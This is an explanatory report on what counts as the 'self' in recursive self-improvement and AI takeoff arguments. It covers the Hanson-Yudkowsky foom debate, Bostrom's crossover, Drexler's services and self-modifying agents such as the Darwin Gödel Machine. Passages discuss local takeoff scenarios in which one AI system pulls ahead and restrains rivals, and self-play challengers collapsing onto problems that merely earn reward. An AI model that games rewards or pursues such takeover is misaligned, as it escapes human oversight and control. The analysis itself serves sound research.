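# Where the self ends in self-improvement arguments about AI takeoff

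## What is the “self” in recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI helps produce better AI, which then helps produce still better AI. Arguments for a rapid AI takeoff depend on this process. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and it may happen quickly or slowly, in one place or in many. In the classic form of the argument, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and that an “intelligence explosion” would follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) credits the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising, and plausibly coining, the phrase “recursive self-improvement” in the 2000s.

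Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which a system's output becomes an input to its next round. Identifying the loop requires first defining the system. In “an AI that improves itself”, the system might be one model, the company that builds it, every organisation doing AI research, or an economy that also supplies the chips and the money. The system's boundary separates what belongs to it from what counts as an outside input. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, treats choosing this boundary as the first step of any analysis, a step that much writing on takeoff skips, and then keeps the boundary fixed for the whole comparison.

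### Four boundaries and one example

Four boundaries cover most of what people have in mind.

| Boundary | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One AI system: its trained weights, and usually its scaffold (the code, prompts and tools that let it act as an agent) | The staff, the training computers, the data, all other models |
| Lab | One company: its staff, its models, its code, the computers it already has | Rival labs, published research, data suppliers, new chips, investors |
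| Ecosystem | All organisations that do AI research | Chip factories, power stations, capital |
| Economy | The ecosystem together with chipmaking, energy and finance | Whatever does not grow with AI's output, such as land |

A single example can be viewed under each meaning of "self". A lab asks its current model, A, to speed up the lab's training code. A rewrites the code, times it, rewrites it again, and halves the computing time that a training run needs. The lab then trains a successor, B, with the faster code. The same computers can now do twice as much training in the same time, and B is more capable than A.

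The first half of this story already happens on a small scale. *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, published by Anthropic in June 2026, describes a test that the company repeats with every model release. Claude, its AI, receives code that trains a small model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Favaro and Clark warn that the multiple depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it shouldn't be read as a speed-up of real training. The test measures how well a model does A's job, which is one step in the loop, and stops before any B exists.

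If the self is the model, A has not improved, because its weights are the same as before it worked on the code. The training code and the lab's best model both got better, but they lie outside A. A model that edits its own scaffold is a clearer case of self-improvement. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, calls this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. Another clearer case is a model that keeps learning after its makers have finished training it, which is what “recursive self-improvement” refers to in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026).

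The usual way to include B in the "self" is to treat the self as a line of descent. Clark does this in passing in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), remarking that each version of Claude could build the next. But if the lab trains B from scratch, B is a different system in the ordinary sense of the word, because it inherits neither A's weights nor its memories and there is no guarantee that it inherits A's aims. It still sounds natural to say that Claude improves Claude, because one product name covers the whole series.

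Sunehag avoids the puzzle about identity by setting two requirements for each step from a system A to its successor B. First, A must have helped produce B, so that changing some part of A would have changed how B came about. Second, B must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work than A needed, or a larger one with the same resources. RSI, on his criterion, is a chain of such steps in which the boundary, the evaluator and the rule for counting work stay fixed. If B is better than A at chemistry but no better at finding the next speed-up, the step does not count. He also scores each step against the system that made it, because a fixed score can become easier to reach from one generation to the next even when improving on the latest system does not get easier.

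The most useful answer seems to be that a successor need not be the same self, provided that the ability to improve is passed on and grows. It is harder to establish whether this happens in practice. Chen and colleagues concede that their classification has no way to record that several improvements belong to one continuously developing system, and they know of no measurement in the papers they surveyed that would do so.

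The puzzle nearly disappears when the boundary of the self is drawn around the whole lab. A, B, the training code, the engineers who checked it and the computers that ran it are all inside, and a company remains the same company when it replaces its staff or its models. The improvement is in the lab's capacity to make models. Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) adopts this view when it forecasts lab workforces of hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI, whose only objective is “to make themselves smarter”. “Themselves” there means the workforce, whichever models make it up at the time. But the lab would have improved just as much if an engineer had written the faster code by hand, so the boundary alone does not identify anything that AI did.

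Now suppose that the lab publishes the trick, or that an engineer takes it to a rival, and the rival trains a model C with it. C does not descend from A in any product line, and for the rival the faster code came from outside. It counts as internal feedback only if the boundary is drawn around the whole ecosystem, where AI research by one organisation's model leads to better AI at another. Eric Drexler argued for this picture in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, where he contrasted recursive improvement of AI technology in distributed systems with self-improvement inside opaque, unitary agents. He returns to it in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, where he argues that the older vision was right that research would automate itself but wrong to expect a single intelligence at the centre. Chen and colleagues likewise write that the gains from automated AI research compound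 “across systems, not within one”. Sunehag notes that a community that shares methods and code can make each later innovation easier without any single lineage that produces itself.

An economy-wide boundary also includes the effects of selling and using B. Cheaper training makes B cheaper to sell, the sales pay for more chips, and chip designers use B at work. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops: AI writes better AI software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chips. Here the industrial base is what improves, and B is one of its many products, so it makes little sense to ask whether B is the same self as A.

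### Any feedback, explosive feedback, full autonomy

People who disagree about whether RSI has begun often define it differently, and most of their definitions do not mention a boundary. Two researchers at METR, which evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, sorted the definitions in a short note on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper they co-wrote. They found that everyone means some feedback from what models can do to how models get better, but people fall into three camps on what else is required. Some, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, count any such feedback as RSI. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, reserves the term for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, in which the annual percentage gain keeps rising. Favaro and Clark require full autonomy, meaning that an AI system designs and develops its own successor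 with no human involvement.

Favaro and Clark report that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, but they say RSI has not arrived, since people still choose which problems to work on. Under the any-feedback definition, the same figure means RSI is well under way. Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, does not dispute that models have become central to building models. He sets three conditions: the loop must be closed, each round must yield a bigger improvement than the last, and the loop must keep running without losing efficiency. He expects friction to prevent these conditions from being met, leaving progress closer to linear than exponential, and he calls the result "lossy self-improvement".

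Even within one company, usage has varied. When Anthropic's institute announced its research agenda in May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) used “recursive self-improvement” for AI that merely helps speed up AI research. The stricter definition followed in June. That same month, Clark distinguished two versions of the term in his own newsletter. Cunningham's *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a longer survey of the terminology since Good, quotes both the “maximalist” version, in which an AI autonomously designs its successor, and the “prosaic” one, in which the productivity of AI labs begins to compound.

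The strength of the feedback and its autonomy can vary independently. In the running example, feedback begins as soon as the lab trains B with A's code, but it isn't fully autonomous if a person set the task, reviewed the result and started the training run. One round isn't enough to tell how strong the feedback is, because that depends on whether B contributes proportionally more to the next round than A did to this one. A lab could keep its staff and still accelerate. It could also remove every human from the process and have progress stall because the remaining ideas were too hard to find. Cunningham and colleagues make this second point against Good, who took it as beyond question that the explosion would follow.

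A definition of RSI also depends on where the boundary of the system is drawn. Any-feedback RSI could describe a single model that tidies up its own prompts or the entire world economy. Favaro and Clark's definition refers to “an AI system”, which suggests a boundary around the model, but it also requires enough compute, so the chips stay outside the system however autonomous it becomes. Lambert's first condition, that the loop be closed, comes closest to specifying a boundary and shows why one is needed. His sources of friction include the limited number of tasks a researcher can hand out to agents and the internal politics of who gets computing resources, both of which lie outside the model but inside the lab. A loop that is open when the boundary is drawn around the model can therefore be closed when it is drawn around the lab. The friction remains, but it now counts as an inefficiency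 within the system rather than a dependence on something outside it.

"Takeoff" is similarly ambiguous. Paul Christiano's 2018 definition, which Cunningham also quotes, ties speed to place by contrasting a breakthrough within a small group (fast) with a continuous acceleration across the broader economy or a large firm (slow). But his numerical test uses only world output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within one year.

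### What counts as an outside input

Because of this confusion, Cunningham and colleagues avoid using RSI as a technical term. They ask instead whether there is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI is enough to speed up AI progress without growth in any outside input. This question is clearer, but answering it requires a list of the outside inputs, and making that list means deciding where the self ends. Their simplest model holds human research labour fixed. They then add the computers used for training, also fixed. In a later extension, higher economic output pays for more computing power and data, so computing power, previously an outside input, becomes part of the loop.

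The choice of boundary can reverse the verdict. A lab's progress might speed up for three years while it doubles its stock of computers each year, paying for them by selling its models. If the boundary is drawn around the lab, the computers are an outside input that grew the whole time, and the test is whether progress would have sped up with a fixed stock. If it would not have, this was ordinary industrial progress, in which more equipment produced more output. If the boundary is drawn around the economy, the purchases are themselves feedback, because earlier models earned the money for them, and the same three years may count as self-improvement. Both verdicts are consistent with the same facts. The first concerns what would happen if the chips stopped arriving, while the second assumes that they keep coming for as long as AI can pay for them.

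Sunehag shows the same shift at the smallest scale. Developers often run a language model inside a controller, a program that writes prompts for the model, checks its answers and tries again. The controller's prompts count as outside help if the boundary is drawn around the model, but as the system's own work if it is drawn around the whole workflow. Two people can therefore watch the same run and disagree about how much “the AI” managed by itself.

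The measured effort behind an improvement also depends on where the boundary of the self is drawn. When a lab hands work from researchers to agents, human hours per improvement can fall while machine computation per improvement rises. Each improvement then takes less effort if only the people are counted, but may take more if the machines are counted too. For this reason, Sunehag puts both inside the boundary and keeps a separate total for each.

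### Whether people can be part of the “self”

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) argues that RSI is better viewed as a property of a whole research system than of an isolated, autonomous agent. The system may include human researchers, computing infrastructure, evaluation procedures and the organisations that deploy successor models. His reason is that somebody or something must test A's good idea, accept it, build it into the training run and release the result before the idea can lead to a better B. Burtsev calls the fraction of the potential gain that remains after these steps "operational closure", and he separates it from autonomy. A lab with many people in the process can have high closure if they check and adopt AI contributions efficiently, while an agent that works alone has low closure if its output keeps failing the checks. In the running example,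 faster code does nothing for B if nobody merges it, even if A wrote it without help.

The objection is that this makes the word cover nearly everything. Lathes make the parts of better lathes, and engineers design processors on computers. Cunningham and colleagues observe that if RSI means a technology contributing to its own improvement, the term could apply to almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. Karpathy more or less accepts this. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* paraphrases him as saying that an intelligence explosion has been going on for decades and is why GDP grows. A term that applies equally to the last fifty years and the next five is little help in working out whether the next five will be different.

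The objection works well against the any-feedback definition but is weaker against a wide boundary as such. Burtsev includes people in the system but also sets a threshold. Gains amplify from one round to the next only if the feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of further research. Most technologies seem to fail such a test. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort, the opposite of a self-amplifying loop. A wide boundary with a strict threshold therefore excludes the lathe.

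If people choose the problems and AI writes the code, calling this self-improvement credits the AI with other people's work. Sunehag's first requirement helps because it can be applied within a system that combines people and AI, by changing or removing the AI part and seeing how much the successor differs. Without such a check, a lab that made progress just by hiring well would look like a self-improving AI. The early literature had less need for this check because Yudkowsky's 2007 “seed AI” was defined as a machine designed to understand and modify itself, without human staff. Whether such a machine could outgrow the economy around it was central to his 2008 dispute with the economist Robin Hanson.

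## Where did the early arguments draw the line?

In Good's argument, the improving unit is a line of machines, each designing the next. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities, which include designing machines. People build only the first, which Good called the last invention they need ever make. The passage, as Yudkowsky quotes it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), mentions no factories, electricity or money.

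The definition guarantees only one step, from the first machine to a better one. If the second machine scores 10 points higher on some scale of design ability, and each later gain is half the one before, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their sum never reaches 20. Every machine in the series designs a better one, as Good required, but there is no explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, called the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems that the improved system can design. The thesis leaves out how long each gain takes. Equal gains produce an explosion if each takes half as long as the last, but progress slows down if each takes twice as long.

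Yudkowsky describes a world in which the premise fails. In that world, a steady rise in performance on most interesting computing tasks takes exponentially more computation, so an AI that reinvests its gains soon gets almost nothing back. Engineers could build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies would achieve only a little more than one. He doubts that we live in that world, because evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This is some evidence that progress does not become so difficult below human level, but much weaker evidence about how quickly research gets harder above it.

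Good's definition also compares the machine with a single person, but nobody designs an advanced computer alone. A machine could outdo every individual engineer and still be a worse designer than the organisation that built it. In another respect, his condition is too strict. Yudkowsky observes that natural selection produced human intelligence even though it cannot write a paper on computer science. He guesses that an explosion could begin well below the level of a von Neumann who thinks very fast and works in many copies, and a machine that started one might still be poor at persuading people. The relevant measure seems to be how good the machine is at improving AI compared with whoever is already doing it, which Good's definition leaves out.

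### A company that improves its own tools

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in late 2008, along with later material. "Foom" was their word for a rapid, local jump in an AI's abilities. Hanson opened with an imaginary firm, UberTool, which owns a set of tools useful for improving one another. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself, and it uses each generation of tools to build the next. When its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries, it suddenly does so and more or less takes over the world. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

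Hanson's real-life candidate for UberTool was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would make people better at building tools, and then led a skilled team that did this for years. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had the right technology, decades of foresight and a tight self-improvement loop, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thought Engelbart had the insight he needed, but argued that most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He asked why, if UberTool is implausible, a small team of AI minds or a single mind should be any more plausible.

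Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, and gave two reasons. One was that the tools did little to improve the part of the work that mattered. Cutting and pasting is better than using a typewriter, but if the typewriter accounts for only a tenth as much of the labour of writing as Engelbart supposed, an expected 20% gain becomes 2%. The hard part happens in the brain, which a word processor does not change. Yudkowsky compared this to an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. If it is run on its own code, it might become 50% faster, but only once, because the extra speed does not make it better at finding further improvements.

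The other reason was the size of the group. If a lab produces 1% of the progress it uses, a tool that makes the lab 50% more productive adds only 0.5% to that progress, because the other 99% still comes from outside at the same pace. Yudkowsky wrote that to get a concentrated foom, you have to "swallow as much as possible of the processes driving" it.

The result of this calculation depends on where the boundary is drawn. If the unit is the whole computing industry, close to 100% of the progress is made inside it, and a tool that everyone adopts counts almost in full. Engelbart's tools did spread across the industry and helped it improve itself, though they did not produce a runaway laboratory. Yudkowsky granted that the mouse took over the world, but as a slow cascade that disappeared into ordinary economic growth.

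### One mind, or an economy of them

Yudkowsky answered the UberTool question by arguing that a mind is a different kind of unit from a toolmaking firm. He divided the history of life and technology into the things that get improved and the process that improves them. Cats, for example, did not redesign the natural selection that shaped them, and people invented science and computers with the same basic brain that the first farmers had. He called the part that stays fixed the "protected" level. Occasionally something altered this level a little, as sex did for evolution and writing did for human thought, and improvement sped up afterwards. He argued that an AI that could rewrite its own source code would have no protected level. If it were too weak, it would get nowhere, like a chimpanzee asked to redesign its brain, but if it were good enough, each improvement would also make it better at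 improving itself.

Hanson objected that this was a new and untested theory of history. As he read it, the arrival of human culture should have raised growth rates far more than farming or industry did, whereas the three transitions look about equally large. He also thought it got causes wrong, since few early farmers could write and what they wrote did little for farming. His more basic objection was to singling out one loop. He argued that dozens of factors usually speed one another up, and the overall result is still steady exponential growth with rare jumps. Anyone who picks two of those factors and leaves out diminishing returns can derive infinite growth.

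Yudkowsky and Hanson both expected AI to change the world quickly by ordinary standards. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later summary, contrasts Yudkowsky's "lightning-fast" change with gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, which understates the speed Hanson expected. He thought historical trends pointed to a transition, lasting several years, to a world economy growing a hundred or a thousand times faster than today's. He rejected the claim, which he restated in *Foom Debate, Again*, that a cheap, unnoticed machine in a basement could become able to take over the world over something like a weekend. At the end of the 2008 exchange, he wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality".

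Part of the dispute over locality was about supplies. Yudkowsky conceded that a software group must buy its chips and power from others and cannot improve what it buys. Molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, might change this by making possible a factory that supplies itself. He imagined a team that already has such factories and gets working computer emulations of human researchers one day before its rivals. If the emulations think ten thousand times faster than people, they can do about a year of research in an hour and use it to make themselves faster, so a one-day lead becomes enormous. He also noted that self-supply comes in degrees, since a device that makes 99% of itself may still need one expensive chip from somebody else.

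Hanson replied with his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky". He argued that futurists habitually imagine space colonies, factories and minds that can do without everyone else, perhaps because people evolved in small, self-sufficient tribes. Isolated groups become more capable over time, but connected groups do too, and they stay ahead because they share a worldwide division of labour. An advance in one place usually depends on advances in many others. A local takeoff would require one field to be both powerful enough to conquer the rest and independent enough to progress without them.

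The other part was about what an AI's ability consists of. Hanson separated a system's architecture, its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small pieces of knowledge and skill it accumulates. If AI improves mainly by gathering content, and developers share standards and trade what they gather, the whole AI sector can grow very fast without any project pulling far ahead. To pull far ahead, a lone project would need a great many architectural insights. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, which Hanson thought nowhere near enough. He saw no evidence that so many powerful insights were waiting to be found close together.

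Yudkowsky thought trade between AIs would be hard. In 2008 nobody could buy ready-made knowledge and plug it into a new AI system, because the designs had too little in common. He suggested that even two AIs with identical code might form different concepts of an apple and be unable to read each other's thoughts about it. A change that one AI made to its own code would be of little use to an AI with different code, so the gains would stay with the AI that made the change. Hanson expected AI designs to converge, as car designs did after the early years when steam and petrol competed.

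Yudkowsky therefore had to defend the premises that the AI's own work could improve whatever limited it, that its improvements would be hard to copy, and that it could get more computing power and materials without waiting for the rest of the economy. Hanson needed only one of these premises to fail badly enough. Yudkowsky countered that sufficiently large returns would make up for weaknesses elsewhere.

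### Local and distributed explosions

Yudkowsky developed this answer in his 2013 paper, which treats the unit as an open question. He borrowed a measure from nuclear physics called *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile of uranium leads to. The reaction grows if *k* is above one and dies out if it is below one. Adding bricks raises *k* because a neutron has more chances to hit an atom before it escapes, so *k* depends on the pile's size. He asked whether an AI, or a world population of AIs, could pass the same threshold, with each improvement leading to more than one further improvement on average. The speed of growth also depends on how quickly the new neutrons arrive. The first man-made pile to sustain a reaction, in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, because it depended on neutrons that arrive late. With the same *k* from immediate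 neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Whether an intelligence explosion is local depends on how far the improvements spread. Yudkowsky asked why, if knowledge compounds, the leading country doesn't get further ahead of the second every year. His answer was that knowledge crosses borders. China was growing at about 8% a year and Australia at about 3%, because China could easily adopt what others had already worked out. The ancestors of humans, by contrast, drew steadily away from those of chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements could not spread to the other species.

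| | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AI designs | Too different to share much knowledge or code | Similar enough to trade both freely |
| Projects | Few, and mostly secretive | Very many |
| Source of an AI's improvement | In the end, mostly its own changes to itself | Mostly other AIs and published research |
| Best use of a discovery | Keep it | Sell it to many others |
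| Projects that fall behind | Fall further behind | Catch up on cheap knowledge |
| Result | One system able to restrain its rivals | Much trade and no global coordination |

Yudkowsky leaned towards the local extreme, mainly because he expected very large returns. In his deliberately exaggerated example, a simple trick gives its finder superintelligence and nanotechnology within five seconds, and a rival is unlikely to find the same trick in that time. Leakage matters little if the leader finishes before anything can leak. But he also reported that open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing algorithms. He said this and Hanson's argument about converging designs had moved him towards taking the global case seriously. He allowed that policy might decide between the two outcomes if they were close.

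### When the system outweighs the world

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that a system's intelligence rises at a rate equal to the "optimisation power" applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance". Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given gain requires. The effort comes partly from the system itself and partly from its developers and the rest of the world. Bostrom's "crossover" is the point at which the system's own contribution exceeds everyone else's.

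Suppose outsiders contribute 10 units of effort a month while the system's contribution grows from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and then 16. The total rises from 11 to 12, 14, 18 and 26. Early doublings of the system's contribution barely raise the total because outsiders do most of the work, but each doubling after the crossover raises it much more. If recalcitrance stays the same, progress at the end is more than twice as fast as at the start. If recalcitrance triples, progress is slower than at the start, even though the system has crossed over. After the crossover the system does most of the work, but whether progress speeds up also depends on recalcitrance. Modern growth models treat that question in more detail.

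The crossover also depends on where we draw the boundary. For a single model, the company's engineers count as outsiders, so the model has to contribute more to its own progress than they and every rival lab do. For the company, the engineers are inside, so it only has to contribute more than the research it takes from elsewhere. A company could in principle do this without AI. The lab Yudkowsky describes, which makes 1% of its own progress, is very far from either point. For all AI research, nearly all the researchers are already inside, so we learn almost nothing from the crossover.

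Drexler's 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, described recursive improvement without the single system whose share Bostrom wanted to measure. Drexler treated AI research as a set of tasks: proposing designs, writing code, preparing data, training systems and testing them. Specialised AI systems can take over these tasks one by one and offer them as services. Improving one service makes the others more productive, and together they produce better services, including better research services. Because the recursion runs through the whole research process, no component has to understand or rewrite itself, and people can go on setting goals and reviewing results. Drexler called the full range of such systems "comprehensive AI services", which includes the development of new services. A lone self-improving agent would then have to improve faster than a research process that already had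 AI of similar quality.

In 2008 Yudkowsky had argued against something close to this. He thought a system with human-like ability at biology research would need a whole mind behind it and could therefore do many other jobs, just as an economy that can make toasters can also make light bulbs. General-purpose language models partly support his view. But a generally capable model can still do one job inside a larger process, so generality alone doesn't bring the recursion back inside one mind. In a September 2021 chat, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a participant proposed confining AI to well-specified tasks whose steps people can check, and someone noted a resemblance to Drexler's services. Yudkowsky's objection this time was more practical. He answered that such systems would be too weak to matter, and that somebody less careful would get to powerful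 AI decades sooner.

### How the predictions fared

About fifteen years after the debate, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored the debate's predictions one at a time. To limit cherry-picking, the essay draws only on the collected debate, and it compares how surprised each man's followers would have been by later events.

Yudkowsky wins on Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts that Hanson admired and that language models have since far surpassed. He also wins, more narrowly, on whether AI would arrive before emulations of human brains. Hanson wins on three points that bear directly on locality. AI designs converged on neural networks, largely transformers; an improvement made for one system now usually helps many others; and computing power mattered far more than Yudkowsky had expected. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind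 about as smart as a human's. The overall verdict is a little in Hanson's favor.

Commenters disputed several of these judgments. One argued that AI systems don't exchange knowledge easily, since there is no simple way to merge the knowledge in two language models. Another, commenting on the copy of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* on the forum LessWrong, thought the scoring was too kind to Hanson, because his picture of AI seemed to require custom engineering for each skill. A third sided with Yudkowsky on sharing, because labs mostly train new models without reusing the old ones. That commenter also gave Yudkowsky the clear advantage on short timelines and general architectures, and Hanson the advantage on computing power, investment and large projects that sell their output.

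The objection about knowledge seems right, but it doesn't undermine most of Hanson's case. Although models share little directly, the researchers who build them share designs, tools and methods, and that is enough to carry an improvement from one project to another. (A later part of this report covers how much leading labs still share.) A bigger limitation is that the scored predictions concern ordinary progress, made mostly by people. They are evidence about what kind of field AI became, but they don't test what happens once AI does most of the research.

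In 2017 DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero, a program that became superhuman at the board game Go after three days of playing against itself, without learning from human games. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took this as evidence against Hanson, since one lab had pulled far ahead without drawing on a market of specialised components. The program had also discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. In about two years, computer Go had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to far beyond human play, without any self-improvement. However, Go is a closed game with fixed rules, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that DeepMind's later program for the messier game StarCraft II needed human data to get started.

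In the 2021 discussion he went further, saying that events had gone past his own position in the direction he had argued for, because simple designs had turned out to generalise and to improve quickly with more computing power. He therefore thought developers might scale a system to somewhat above human level without any recursive self-improvement. "You could have fast capability gain well before anything like a FOOM started", he wrote, and AI might then stay for a while at levels short of superintelligence. He still expected a system to foom once it was well past humans in every respect.

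This remark separates two ideas that the 2008 debate had joined. A takeoff could begin quickly because a company bought more chips, without any AI improving an AI. Such a gain would not be self-sustaining by the test that Cunningham and colleagues propose, since an outside input was growing throughout. Scaling also explains how both sides can claim the same models as support. The models' simple, general design fits Yudkowsky's view of minds, while their need for many chips fits Hanson's view that no project is self-sufficient and means that much of the cause of their improvement lies outside the model.

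### Facts and boundaries

Much of the two men's disagreement was factual and didn't depend on what anyone calls the self. They differed on how quickly AI research gets harder, how many large insights remain, how easily improvements can be copied and how much an AI depends on outside supplies. Evidence can settle these questions, and on copying and computing power it has mostly favored Hanson so far.

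Other differences come from measuring different things. The two did not really disagree about what happened to Engelbart, whose team failed while its ideas improved a whole industry. Whether that counts as recursive improvement depends on whether the unit is the team or the industry. Whether something counts as a "foom" similarly depends on the point of comparison. Yudkowsky remarked that humanity is in a foom relative to the rest of the biosphere, and he wanted to reserve the word for things that go very fast "relative to *you*". A world economy that doubles every month is an explosion to someone living at today's pace, but a competitive market to a firm that grows along with it.

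The hardest case mixes the two kinds of dispute. Suppose that AIs trade improvements freely and none gets ahead of the others, as Hanson expected. In Yudkowsky's summary of Hanson's view, the AIs, their human owners and the surrounding economy improve together. Yudkowsky's own version of the global scenario leaves out biological humans, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a brain. He compared people to a country in which no one can invest. Both men could accept that no single AI would pull far ahead of the others and still disagree about whether AIs as a group would pull far ahead of humans. Knowing how many AI projects are competing, or how fast they copy one another, would not settle that disagreement, which depends on how much of the gain reaches people who own the machines but cannot be upgraded like them.

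## How far can one model improve itself?

Yudkowsky's 2008 argument relied on an AI that could rewrite its own source code at every level. A language model could try to change its scaffold, its weights, or the recipe for its successor. The scaffold is ordinary code and text, so a model that can program can edit it in minutes. The weights are billions of numbers, and in practice changing them means more training. The recipe is the training code, data and settings from which a lab builds its next model.

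### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of itself. Its starting code has one part that acts on the world, perhaps badly, and another that searches for proofs. The proof searcher has axioms describing the hardware, the starting code, whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. It checks candidate rewrites, each paired with an attempted proof. When it finds a valid proof that switching to a rewrite now yields more utility than leaving the code alone, the machine switches, even if the rewrite replaces the proof searcher.

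The comparison with leaving the code alone is strict, because an unchanged machine would keep searching for better rewrites. Suppose a rewrite saves a little time but deletes the proof searcher, and another hour of searching would turn up a much larger saving. The machine can't prove that switching now is better, because it isn't, so it keeps searching. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, relative to its axioms and utility function.

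The drawback is that the machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove. Schmidhuber downplays this by arguing that people can't do much without a proof either. That seems wrong about AI research, where engineers constantly adopt changes because a test showed that they help. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that some limitation is unavoidable. If proposed changes can depend on how the checking program will judge them, no checker that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject every false one. If the length of each test is capped and the number of proposals is known and finite, a program can check them all, but it then finds improvements only as the capped tests measure them, which is also true of working systems.

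### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested changes instead of requiring proof that they help. Their system starts from one simple coding agent, a language model in a scaffold with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring high scorers with few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own coding tests, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code. The resulting child tries 10 coding tasks. If it can no longer edit code, the system discards it. Otherwise, it tries 50 more tasks and joins the archive. The best children also take a 200-task test.

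After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best Polyglot agent had scored 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, so its gain on the full benchmark was nearly a third smaller than it had first appeared. The useful edits were fairly mundane. They let the agents view files by line range, replace exact strings, and make several attempts at a task, with a model picking the best.

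Much of this improvement carried over to a different model and benchmark. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the older model used in the search, the original scaffold scored 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which had not been used in its search. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, with the agent evolved on Polyglot scoring 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original agent.

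*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving agents, stresses that a stronger agent does not necessarily have a stronger improvement mechanism. The best evidence that these agents also became better at improving themselves is a control run in which the original agent wrote all the modifications. Gains in that run tapered off quickly, so the evolved agents seem to have been better at it. But Zhang and colleagues did not measure this ability directly. They assume that it rises with coding skill, since editing one's own scaffold is a coding task.

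The model's weights, the benchmark and the rules for choosing parent agents stayed fixed. Schmid's *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a later system, Hyperagents, which can also edit the code that creates new agents. Some of the resulting improvements helped in other runs and tasks, but the agents could not change the scoring code.

### Loops that change the weights

A model can also produce its own training material. In the self-play methods that Chen and colleagues review, one base model acts as both challenger and solver. The challenger sets problems at the edge of the solver's ability, and both train on the results, without any human-written tasks. This works well where a program can check the answers. Elsewhere, training collapses by default. In one common form of collapse, the challenger settles on a narrow range of problems that happen to earn reward.

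The most autonomous published example in their survey is A-Evolve-Training. Over several weeks, it put a 30-billion-parameter model through four rounds of post-training, the stage after initial training on bulk text. It proposed changes to data and settings, launched the runs and decided what to keep. The resulting model came eighth out of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 compared with 0.87 for the top human entry. People had set the objective and the range of permitted changes.

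### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve improves programs other than itself, and some of them are used to build its successors. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a loop in which Gemini models propose changes to promising programs in a database, an automatic evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the database supplies material for the next round. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user typically supplies both the evaluator and the starting program.

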